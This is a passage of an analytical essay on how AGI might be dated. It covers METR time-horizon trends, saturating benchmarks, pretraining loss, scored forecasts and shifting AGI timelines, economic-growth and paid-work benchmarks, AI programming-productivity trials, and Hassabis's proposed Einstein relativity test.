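The last row is also the least reliable. METR has not measured 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks with almost no faults in them. The dates in that row therefore depend on the curve used to estimate the horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, the 99% horizon would be only 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the middle date in the last row would be about seven months earlier.

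By December 2026, the 50% horizon would be about 20 hours at the slowest of the three growth rates and about 100 hours at the fastest. Both are above 16 hours, so the January set of tasks cannot show which rate has been right over the past year.

Past growth also doesn't show which rate will hold. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been shifting computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. A company can raise reinforcement learning's share of its budget from 1% to 50% only once. After that, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. Growth could instead speed up if AI does more of the research on improving AI.

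Other measures give conflicting evidence on whether progress has already sped up. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, built from a programming test called WeirdML, showed none. Models taking WeirdML get five attempts and no outside tools, unlike in most of their recent training.

### From long tasks to AGI

An AI that could complete month-long software tasks would not, by that alone, meet any of the definitions of AGI in this dispute. To date AGI from time horizons, someone would have to say how long a horizon it requires and on which tasks. METR warns against treating its horizons as a measure of AI's ability to do jobs, for reasons that also apply to AGI. Its human testers are new to each task, so they are more like freelancers than experienced staff. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity,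 and it expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by factors of ten or more. Unlike most jobs, the tasks also have clear instructions and automatic grading.

Automatic grading can overstate a model's ability even in software. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, people who maintain open-source programs would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified.

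In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal research tasks. He estimated that the best 80% horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours in early September, while the companies' figures imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he compared the same models on both scales, the gap shrank to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

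Naam calculated his figure of 26.7 hours from scores on Epoch AI's index; METR did not measure it. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Such errors seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. If real work always lagged benchmarks by a factor of 33, the dates in the table would be about five doublings later, or 1.8 years at the middle rate. If the gap is growing, as Naam thinks, the delay would grow too.

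Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rises steadily after that. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the fast growth in those years. If so, extending the same trend to month-long tasks gives a date that is too early.

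### Tests that run out

Most benchmarks become too easy to measure progress much sooner than METR's tasks did. In January 2025 the best score on the full set of Humanity's Last Exam was 8%, according to Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2. Fable used tools such as web search, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but a gain of 66 points in 22 months is far too large for tools alone to explain. The best score on FrontierMath had reached 94% by September, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months.

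Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about three points a month. If they kept rising at that rate, they would reach 100% around August 2027, but that date has no particular connection with AGI.

A saturated test cannot show how far there is to go, because very different models get the same score on it. Suppose that, in the formula behind Epoch AI's index, the train benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4. A model with a capability of 3 should score about 98%, and one with a capability of 4 should score 99.97%, a difference of about two tasks out of 100. A model with a capability of 10 would also score about 100%, so the benchmark could not separate it from the second model, although the capability gap between them is six times the gap between the first two. If AGI were at a capability of 5, the third model would be well past it and the first two would not have reached it.

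Scores near the bottom of the scale hide differences between models in the same way. Models that scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March may have been close to learning the games or nowhere near it. As a result, benchmark scores often stay flat for a long time, jump suddenly, and then flatten again, even if the models improve steadily throughout. A forecast will be too high if it extends the steep part of that curve and too low if it relies only on the flat part at the start.

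### A measure with no top score

OpenAI published a different kind of measure in November 2026. A language model's maker first trains it to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining, before training it to solve problems or answer questions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, which is 4 if the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

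Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

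Many benchmarks became useless once models got full marks on them. Loss avoids this problem because no model can predict text perfectly. Some text, such as a random password in a piece of code, is unpredictable, so loss has a lowest possible value, but nobody knows what it is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to share loss figures so that they can compare models and agree on safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks loss is a good candidate for one of the measures used for this.

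The acceleration may not last. gw (2026) pointed out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming together at once. If gw is right, the steep fall combines two years of delayed progress with computing power that OpenAI already had, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. gw does not claim to have proved this but thinks METR should have discussed it. But Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027. Figures from the next few models should help show who is right.

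Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve and explained that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, so a forecast based on loss alone would have missed it.

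Nobody knows what loss an AGI would have. OpenAI's curve can show that base models are improving quickly but, like a benchmark score, it can't be used to date AGI without other evidence.

### Who has been too slow, and who too fast

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

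Some forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, yet he had predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year. With three months left, the best score was almost three times as high.

Ajeya Cotra also underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours within weeks of her forecast.

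Forecasts have also overestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 that ends in superintelligence, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that its measurable predictions for 2025 were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this figure to 75%.

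Gary Marcus and other critics point to a much older record of mistaken predictions of AGI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

Todd and Marcus can both be right because Todd scored forecasts of things like test results and revenue over a year or two, while critics like Marcus collect predictions of AGI itself. A forecaster can underestimate next year's FrontierMath score and still overestimate how much of human ability that score reflects. Someone who in 2024 expected a FrontierMath score of 30% and AGI by 2026 would have underestimated the score and, by most definitions of AGI, expected AGI too early.

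The critics' list of failed predictions is also one-sided because, until AGI arrives, only predictions that were too early can be shown to be wrong. Simon's deadline passed in 1985, but nobody can yet show that a forecast of 2080 is wrong. The list would therefore contain only overoptimistic dates even if most forecasters had been too pessimistic.

Todd's record also has a weakness, because his forecasts all cover the same 18 months. One surprise, such as reinforcement learning working better than expected, could have made hundreds of them too low. The record is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting bias than hundreds of independent errors would be, but it is still a good reason to distrust anyone who says confidently that scores are about to level off.

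### What researchers thought in 2025

Critics of the labs often cite a survey in a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the researchers who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The survey question was about a method, not a date. A researcher could agree with the majority and still expect AGI by 2030 through some new idea. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach. If scaling up means larger pretraining runs, the jump from GPT-4o to o3 partly supports the majority, because most of the improvement came from other methods. If it includes reinforcement learning, companies have since scaled that up a great deal, and models have improved faster than AI experts expected.

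The answers therefore show what researchers thought before ARC-AGI-3, Astra and the mathematical results of 2026. Some of the 76% may well hold the same view today, but citing the figure as current opinion is like citing GPT-5's score on the scorecard of human abilities as Astra's.

### Kokotajlo's changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, has repeatedly changed his forecast in public. Some of the movement that headlines described as a delay and then a return to 2027 comes from a change in the milestone being forecast.

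| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, median somewhat later |
| Around the end of 2025 | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | 50% chance before 2029 |
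| November 2026 | Same | Likely in 2027 |

A forecast's most likely year can be earlier than its median. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest thinly over later decades, 2027 is the most likely single year, but on that forecast AGI will probably come later. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to this effect to *AI 2027* in November 2025. News reports missed the distinction. The Gentle Light's *Leading AI expert delays timeline for AI's possible harm to humanity* described a shift from 2027 to the early 2030s for autonomous coding, with superintelligence possible in 2034. The forecasters replied that they had never been confident of 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

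Their estimates got later in 2025, though, and then earlier again. After just three months, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding about a year and a half earlier. Two of the reasons were a shorter doubling time and a different 80% horizon that an AI would need. The nine dates in the table of extrapolations differ because of the same kinds of assumption.

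The November revision was based instead on estimates by METR staff who had studied Anthropic from the inside. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

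They then tried several ways of extending the trend to the point where AI could replace all human researchers. Their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Extending the rate at which AI's research judgement improves gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect that milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would meet almost any definition of AGI that leaves out physical tasks.

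These forecasts depend heavily on evidence that few people can inspect. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also said that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret what they saw.

The speed-up at Anthropic could plausibly be a single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI may have had earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist compared the labs' scores on Epoch AI's index in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed steady. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each company had a single boost, the doubling at Anthropic does not show that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and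 there is less reason to expect a further acceleration in 2027.

Anthropic's progress should speed up noticeably within months if Lifland and colleagues are right, and continue at about its present speed if nostalgebraist is right. This makes Lifland and colleagues' forecast one of the few AGI forecasts that people can soon check.

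## Economic growth and paid work as the test

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests or from inside the companies that build AI. Satya Nadella proposed measuring economic growth, which no lab can produce on its own. In the February 2025 interview in which he dismissed AGI announcements as benchmark hacking, he said that "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%" (transcript in Patel, *Satya Nadella*).

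### Nadella's argument

Patel had asked what Microsoft would do with its AI if the revenue from it grew from $13 billion a year to $130 billion. Nadella answered that he would look first for growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. People compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, he said, so it should bring growth on that scale. He expected the main winners to be the ordinary businesses that use AI, not technology companies. If AI makes those businesses more productive, the whole economy grows faster, and the companies selling AI do well too.

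He was loose about the number. For rich countries he mentioned 10%, 7% and 5% in a single breath, and then he settled on 10% for the world. These are very different targets:

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 20 years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 14 | 2.7 |
| 7% | 10 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 7 | 6.7 |

He also said, mistakenly, that rich countries grow at about 2%, or zero after inflation. The usual 2% figure is already adjusted for inflation, so AI would have to add about eight percentage points a year to raise growth to 10%.

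The other part of his argument concerns investment. Patel asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion on computing and not $800 billion, since 10% growth in a $100 trillion world economy is worth $10 trillion a year. Nadella replied that a company can build ahead of its customers for a while, but "at some point, the supply and demand have to map". He therefore watches how much customers pay to use AI models. Patel noted that the railway builders of the Industrial Revolution had not waited for ticket sales, and Nadella replied that a lot of money had been lost.

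Nadella did not say what return the investment must earn. If, for example, a company spends $80 billion on data centres that last five years and wants to earn 10% a year on the money, it needs about $21 billion a year after running costs. If it spends the same amount every year, by the fifth year it will have five sets of data centres to pay for and will need about $106 billion a year. That is a lot for one company but only about 0.1% of the world economy. Even Patel's $800 billion a year would require only about 1%.

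AI investment could therefore pay off with growth far below 10%. Nadella tends to treat investment returns and economic growth as one question. When a CNN interviewer asked him in July 2026 whether AI was a bubble, he said its productivity gains had to become growth across the whole economy, or "we're not going to have this movie end well" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). But investors could profit from AI that made one industry much more efficient, and could lose money on AI that transformed the economy if competition drove its price down to what it costs to run.

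### How fast the American economy is growing

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is close to the lowest of Nadella's figures, but the economy grew by only about 1.1% during the quarter and would have to keep up that pace for a year to grow by 4.3%.

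The U.S. economy grew at a rate of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the last quarter of that year (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The average growth rate since 1947 is 3.1%. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026.

AI contributed to the fast quarter, mostly because companies were building the equipment to run it. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that, on first estimates, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4% annual rate and spending on software at 9.6%. Home building shrank at a 3.3% rate, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centres.

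Much of that investment added less to GDP than it seems. When a company buys $1 billion of imported chips, investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount for imports, so GDP stays the same. The economist James Hamilton made this point in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), and added that the biggest change from the previous quarter was in inventories, goods that companies had produced but not yet sold.

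The construction of data centres also shows that investors expect AI to be valuable, but it does not show what AI can do. The builders' wages will count as growth in 2026 even if the investors are wrong.

Output per hour of work is a better measure, because AI that does people's work should raise it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, revised from a first estimate of 2.1%. The 2.4% increase is close to the annual average of 2.2% since 1947 and 2.3% since the end of 2019.

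In that quarter alone, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, while hours worked did not change. For corporations outside finance, it rose by 5.0% over the year. People who think AI is already transforming the economy can cite these figures, but manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year, and quarterly figures vary for many reasons. A month earlier, the bureau had estimated the quarter's rise at 3.6%.

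Productivity growth has picked up since the 2010s, when it averaged about 1.5% a year. It is hard to credit AI with the increase, because the faster average starts in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Even so, if AI were adding one percentage point a year to the older rate, the total would be 2.5%, close to what the bureau measured.

### From cheaper tasks to growth

Even very useful AI might add only modestly to growth. Suppose AI halves the cost of tasks that make up 20% of everything an economy produces. That saves 10% of output, and people can use the freed time and money to produce about 10% more. This is a one-time gain. If businesses take a decade to adopt the AI, annual growth rises by about one percentage point during that decade, for example from 2% to 3%, and then falls back.

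Each further halving of the cost of the same tasks adds less to output. If the economy's output originally costs $100, of which $20 pays for tasks that AI can do, three successive halvings reduce the total cost to $90, $85 and then $82.50. With the same resources and the same mix of goods, output rises by 11%, then 6%, then 3%. Even if AI did those tasks for free, the other $80 of work would remain, so output could never rise more than 25% above its original level.

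Tasks that AI cannot do hold growth back in this way because most products need several kinds of work. If a building firm spends a fifth of its budget on design and permits, it still has to put up the walls even if design and permits become free. As AI's tasks get cheaper, they also become a smaller share of costs, and the remaining work matters more.

By the same reasoning, Nadella's 10% is a demanding test. An economy that grows at 10% a year for ten years ends up 2.1 times as large as one that grows at 2%. To produce that difference by making tasks free, AI would have to take over tasks worth about 53% of output within the decade. Workers' pay happened to be 52.7% of output in the bureau's figures for American business, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. So in this simple model, AI would have to do work worth as much as all paid labour, at no cost. Patel reached a similar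 conclusion by comparing the extra output with total human wages of about $60 trillion. He thought 10% growth depended on "getting something like AGI working".

The model leaves out two things that could make growth faster. First, people may buy far more of something when it gets cheaper. Nadella told Patel that this happened when cloud computing made servers cheaper, and that Microsoft's cloud business in India became much larger than its server software business there had ever been. If people respond to cheap AI this way, the tasks it does will not shrink as a share of the economy, and each fall in cost will keep adding to growth. Second, AI could speed up research, including research on robots that do the physical work, and the fixed $80 in the example would then start to fall too.

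The opposite possibility is that people keep creating new work for themselves. Nadella gave the example of an AI agent that sorts his inbox, leaving him to review the drafts it selects for him. If AI learns to do that as well, he said, "there will be a third thing". Patel replied that horses are still useful on some terrain, but nobody employs millions of them. So far people have found new work when machines took over old tasks, as Nadella expects, but those machines could not learn the new tasks. If an AI could learn them as quickly and cheaply as people do, employers would have little reason to hire a person.

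### AGI without fast growth

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, is the best-known argument that powerful AI would change the economy slowly. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and adopting those products, and the speed of adoption depends on how fast people and organisations change. Their precedent is again electricity. Factory owners first replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work.

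Nadella expects something similar. He said that a multinational company used to forecast its sales by fax and interoffice memo, and that spreadsheets and email improved the forecast only because staff changed the whole process. He thinks office work must now change in the same way. He also thinks the law will slow AI down, because somebody has to be liable for what an AI does and no society will let a person escape blame by saying "AI did that". In November 2026, after he had called himself "AGI-pilled", he still told reporters that the most important issue was "how do you ensure that an economy can diffuse this technology broadly", according to Slashdot.

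Growth figures could understate even a very capable system if businesses adopt it slowly. Suppose an AGI doubles the output of any business that reorganises around it. If businesses producing 3% of the economy's output reorganise each year, the AGI adds about three points to growth, raising it from, say, 2% to 5%. If businesses producing 8% do so, growth reaches 10%. The AGI is the same in both cases, so Nadella's measure depends as much on managers and courts as on AI.

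There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Customers can use it over the internet without rebuilding a factory first. New companies can organise themselves around AI from the start and take business from slower ones. An AGI could also do much of the reorganising itself. Some companies have already changed quickly. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites figures from Google's chief executive that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code in late 2024 and 75% in 2026. Code is an easy case, though, because programmers can test it immediately and using it requires no new laws.

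### Fast growth without AGI

Economies have grown at 10% a year without AI. China averaged roughly that rate for three decades from about 1980, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. Ireland's GDP rose by about 25% in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved assets there on paper. In the third quarter of 2020, American GDP grew at an annual rate of more than 30% as businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns.

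A useful version of Nadella's criterion therefore has to require several years of fast growth across the rich countries as a group, since they have no richer countries to catch up with. Even then, an AI that nobody would call AGI might meet it, for example one that could only design very cheap power stations but produced a long boom by doing so.

Still, five years of 10% growth in the rich world would be strong evidence of AI that can do most kinds of work, since few other things could cause it. The lack of such growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against AGI, because an AGI that arrived with Astra in September would have had less than a month to affect third-quarter growth.

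People who care about living standards rather than the word "AGI" have less reason to worry about these problems. *Microsoft's Nadella Questions AI Race* (Das, 2026) highlights the line "Intelligence is an input to economic growth, not a measure of it". By the same logic, growth is a poor measure of intelligence.

### Paid tasks and whole projects

Researchers have tried to gauge AI's economic impact without waiting for national statistics, by testing it on the kind of work people are paid to do. Two such benchmarks came out in autumn 2025, with very different results.

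OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under 48% of the time. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

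This scale counts ties as wins, so a model that equals a professional can score above 50%. If two equally good accountants each won 40% of their comparisons and tied the other 20%, each would score 60%. By March 2026, though, the leading model scored well above any plausible threshold for equality with professionals.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. The projects had taken more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000 in total. Each agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Many of the failed projects were unfinished,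 had damaged files, or were of a quality no client would pay for.

The team, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, included Dan Hendrycks, who also led the scorecard of ten human abilities. Their result is from October 2025, so it describes agents several generations older than Astra.

In the same season, AI did nearly as well as professionals on one benchmark of paid work, GDPval, and failed almost completely on the other, which uses freelance projects. This is partly because the tasks differ. Most GDPval tasks produce documents, slides or spreadsheets, which language models handle well. Many of the freelance projects require a video or a three-dimensional model, which an agent has to make with specialised software and then check by eye.

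Length also matters, since a GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours on average, while the average freelance project took 29. If a project consists of five separate pieces of work, each with a 48% chance of being good enough, all five will be good enough only about 2.5% of the time. The exact match with the real score is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how a system can do well on parts of a job yet almost never complete all of it.

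The scoring rules widen the gap because an expert who has to choose between two flawed reports will still pick one, so a model can win with work that a client would send back.

Both benchmarks also leave out a large part of most jobs. Their tasks come with complete instructions and all the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to find out what the boss wants. Most of the tasks could be done remotely, so neither benchmark covers cooking, bedside nursing or construction, which count towards any measure of the whole economy.

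### Does AI make programmers faster?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised trial METR ran to measure what happens when skilled people use AI in their own work. Programmers listed jobs they already planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random which jobs they could use AI for. Since the same people worked with and without AI, differences in skill between programmers could not explain the result.

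*IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for AI-assisted programming, describes a study in which sixteen programmers completed 246 jobs on projects they had worked on for five years on average. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but the jobs took 19% longer with AI.

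The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few participants, and METR's estimate ranged from 2% to 39%. But the programmers' impressions differed greatly from METR's measurements, which casts doubt on the many surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

Other experiments have found that AI speeds programmers up. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) lists a controlled experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which AI greatly reduced the time a task took, and field studies by Cui and colleagues, in which the gains depended heavily on the setting. The programmers in Peng and colleagues' experiment wrote a small web server from scratch. METR's programmers worked on large projects they knew very well, so the AI needed more context and they had less to gain from it. They also had to review and correct its suggestions.

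METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools. This time, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some jobs from the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. If AI helps most with those jobs, the trial underestimated its benefit. METR announced in February 2026 that it would change the design.

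These results are too old to show how Astra affects programmers, but they show that the slowdown did not last. People who still cite the 19% slowdown as evidence against AGI are relying on data about models from early 2025.

Faster programmers do not always make a company faster, either. *Vibe Coding* cites records that the firm Faros AI gathered from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The problem of the remaining $80 thus also appears inside a single firm, where checking code becomes the main cost once writing it gets cheap. The comparison may overstate the harm, since a rise from one incident a year to two counts as a 100% increase.

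These studies and exam-style scores can disagree without either being wrong. When METR ran its first trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already solve more than 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the programming test that OpenAI later abandoned. But that score only measures whether a model can write the fix. In METR's trial, a person also had to explain the problem to the model, wait for an answer, check it, and be willing to take responsibility for the result, so a model that was good at writing fixes could still waste the person's time.

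### What revenue shows

AI companies prefer to point to their sales, which are harder to manipulate than a benchmark because a company can train a model for a test but can't easily get millions of customers to keep paying. Sales have also grown fast. Patel once asked Nadella about the labs' projections of $100 billion in revenue, and *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* interpreted his answer as polite scepticism about OpenAI's forecast of that amount for 2027. Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion in annualised revenue for July 2026, but that covers OpenAI and Anthropic together. OpenAI could still miss its own forecast, though the forecast no longer looks far-fetched.

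"Annualised" usually means the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so the companies had sold about $8.3 billion of AI in a month. That is a remarkable amount for such young businesses. A year of sales at that rate would come to about $100 billion, or 0.1% of a $100 trillion world economy.

Revenue shows that customers think AI is worth its price. They may be wrong, as METR's first group of programmers were when they believed a tool was saving them time though it was slowing them down. A company that has bought AI for all its staff may also be experimenting, and may cancel next year. Revenue also does not show profit, because a lab can sell $100 of AI that costs $120 to provide.

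Adding up AI companies' sales can also count the same money more than once. If a software firm pays Anthropic $60 to use a model and charges a customer $100 for the finished product, the two companies report $160 in combined sales, though the customer paid only $100.

Revenue can also understate what AI can do. If the price of AI falls by 90% and customers use five times as much of it, revenue halves while AI does five times as much work. A cheap AGI with many competitors might therefore earn less than an expensive model that only writes code. OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft had the same flaw because it tied AGI to profits.

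## Evidence that could settle the dispute

Both sides can reconcile their views with the evidence from growth, sales and benchmark scores, partly because they never agreed in advance how to interpret it. Some people have made such agreements. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it would not. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) specifies that growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump like that of 2020 would not count.

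A decisive test of AGI would have to meet four conditions. Both sides should agree on the pass mark before anyone runs the test, no model should have been able to memorise the answers, and the judges should have nothing to gain from the result. The fourth condition, and the hardest to meet, is that both sides say beforehand which result would change their minds. ARC-AGI-3 met the first three fairly well, but ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so Astra's 99.9% could not settle the question.

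### Rediscovering relativity

Demis Hassabis is one of the few executives who have named a result that would convince them that AGI had been achieved. He said in February 2026 that if a model trained only on knowledge up to 1911 passed his Einstein test by deriving general relativity, "that would be AGI," according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

The pass mark is not fully settled. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes the test with a cut-off of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers as the goal. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and a first calculation of how gravity bends light. An AI with the 1911 cut-off would start with these results, which an AI with the 1901 cut-off would have to find for itself.

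Astra can't take this test because its training data covered relativity. The test would require a new model trained only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest such model they knew of, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They tried to filter out later writing, but the model still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later facts can enter the training data through misdated documents or modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

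*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks of later text into the training data by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cut-off suggests a leak. But a single modern footnote about curved space could spoil the Einstein test, and questions about historical events would probably not reveal it.

Old text is also scarce and badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cut-off would leave less text. If a model of that size failed to discover relativity, that would be weak evidence about what the models of late 2026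 can do.

A cheaper approach is to disguise the history given to a modern model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a much easier task, in which a small OpenAI model had to pick which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the known facts. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names. With the names replaced, it did no better than guessing overall, but it still picked relativity over Lorentz's aether every time because it recognised a formula. The disguise therefore failed on the kind of discovery Hassabis has in mind.

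Attempts to get AI to make an Einstein-style breakthrough have mostly failed. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla prompted it with a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but most only imitated the language of old physics.

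In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, argues that language models have a more basic problem than poor data. He thinks they can generalise from many examples and are getting good at deducing consequences from premises, but he believes they are structurally incapable of proposing an explanation to start from. Einstein had to do this because he had very few observations to generalise from, and nobody can deduce a premise.

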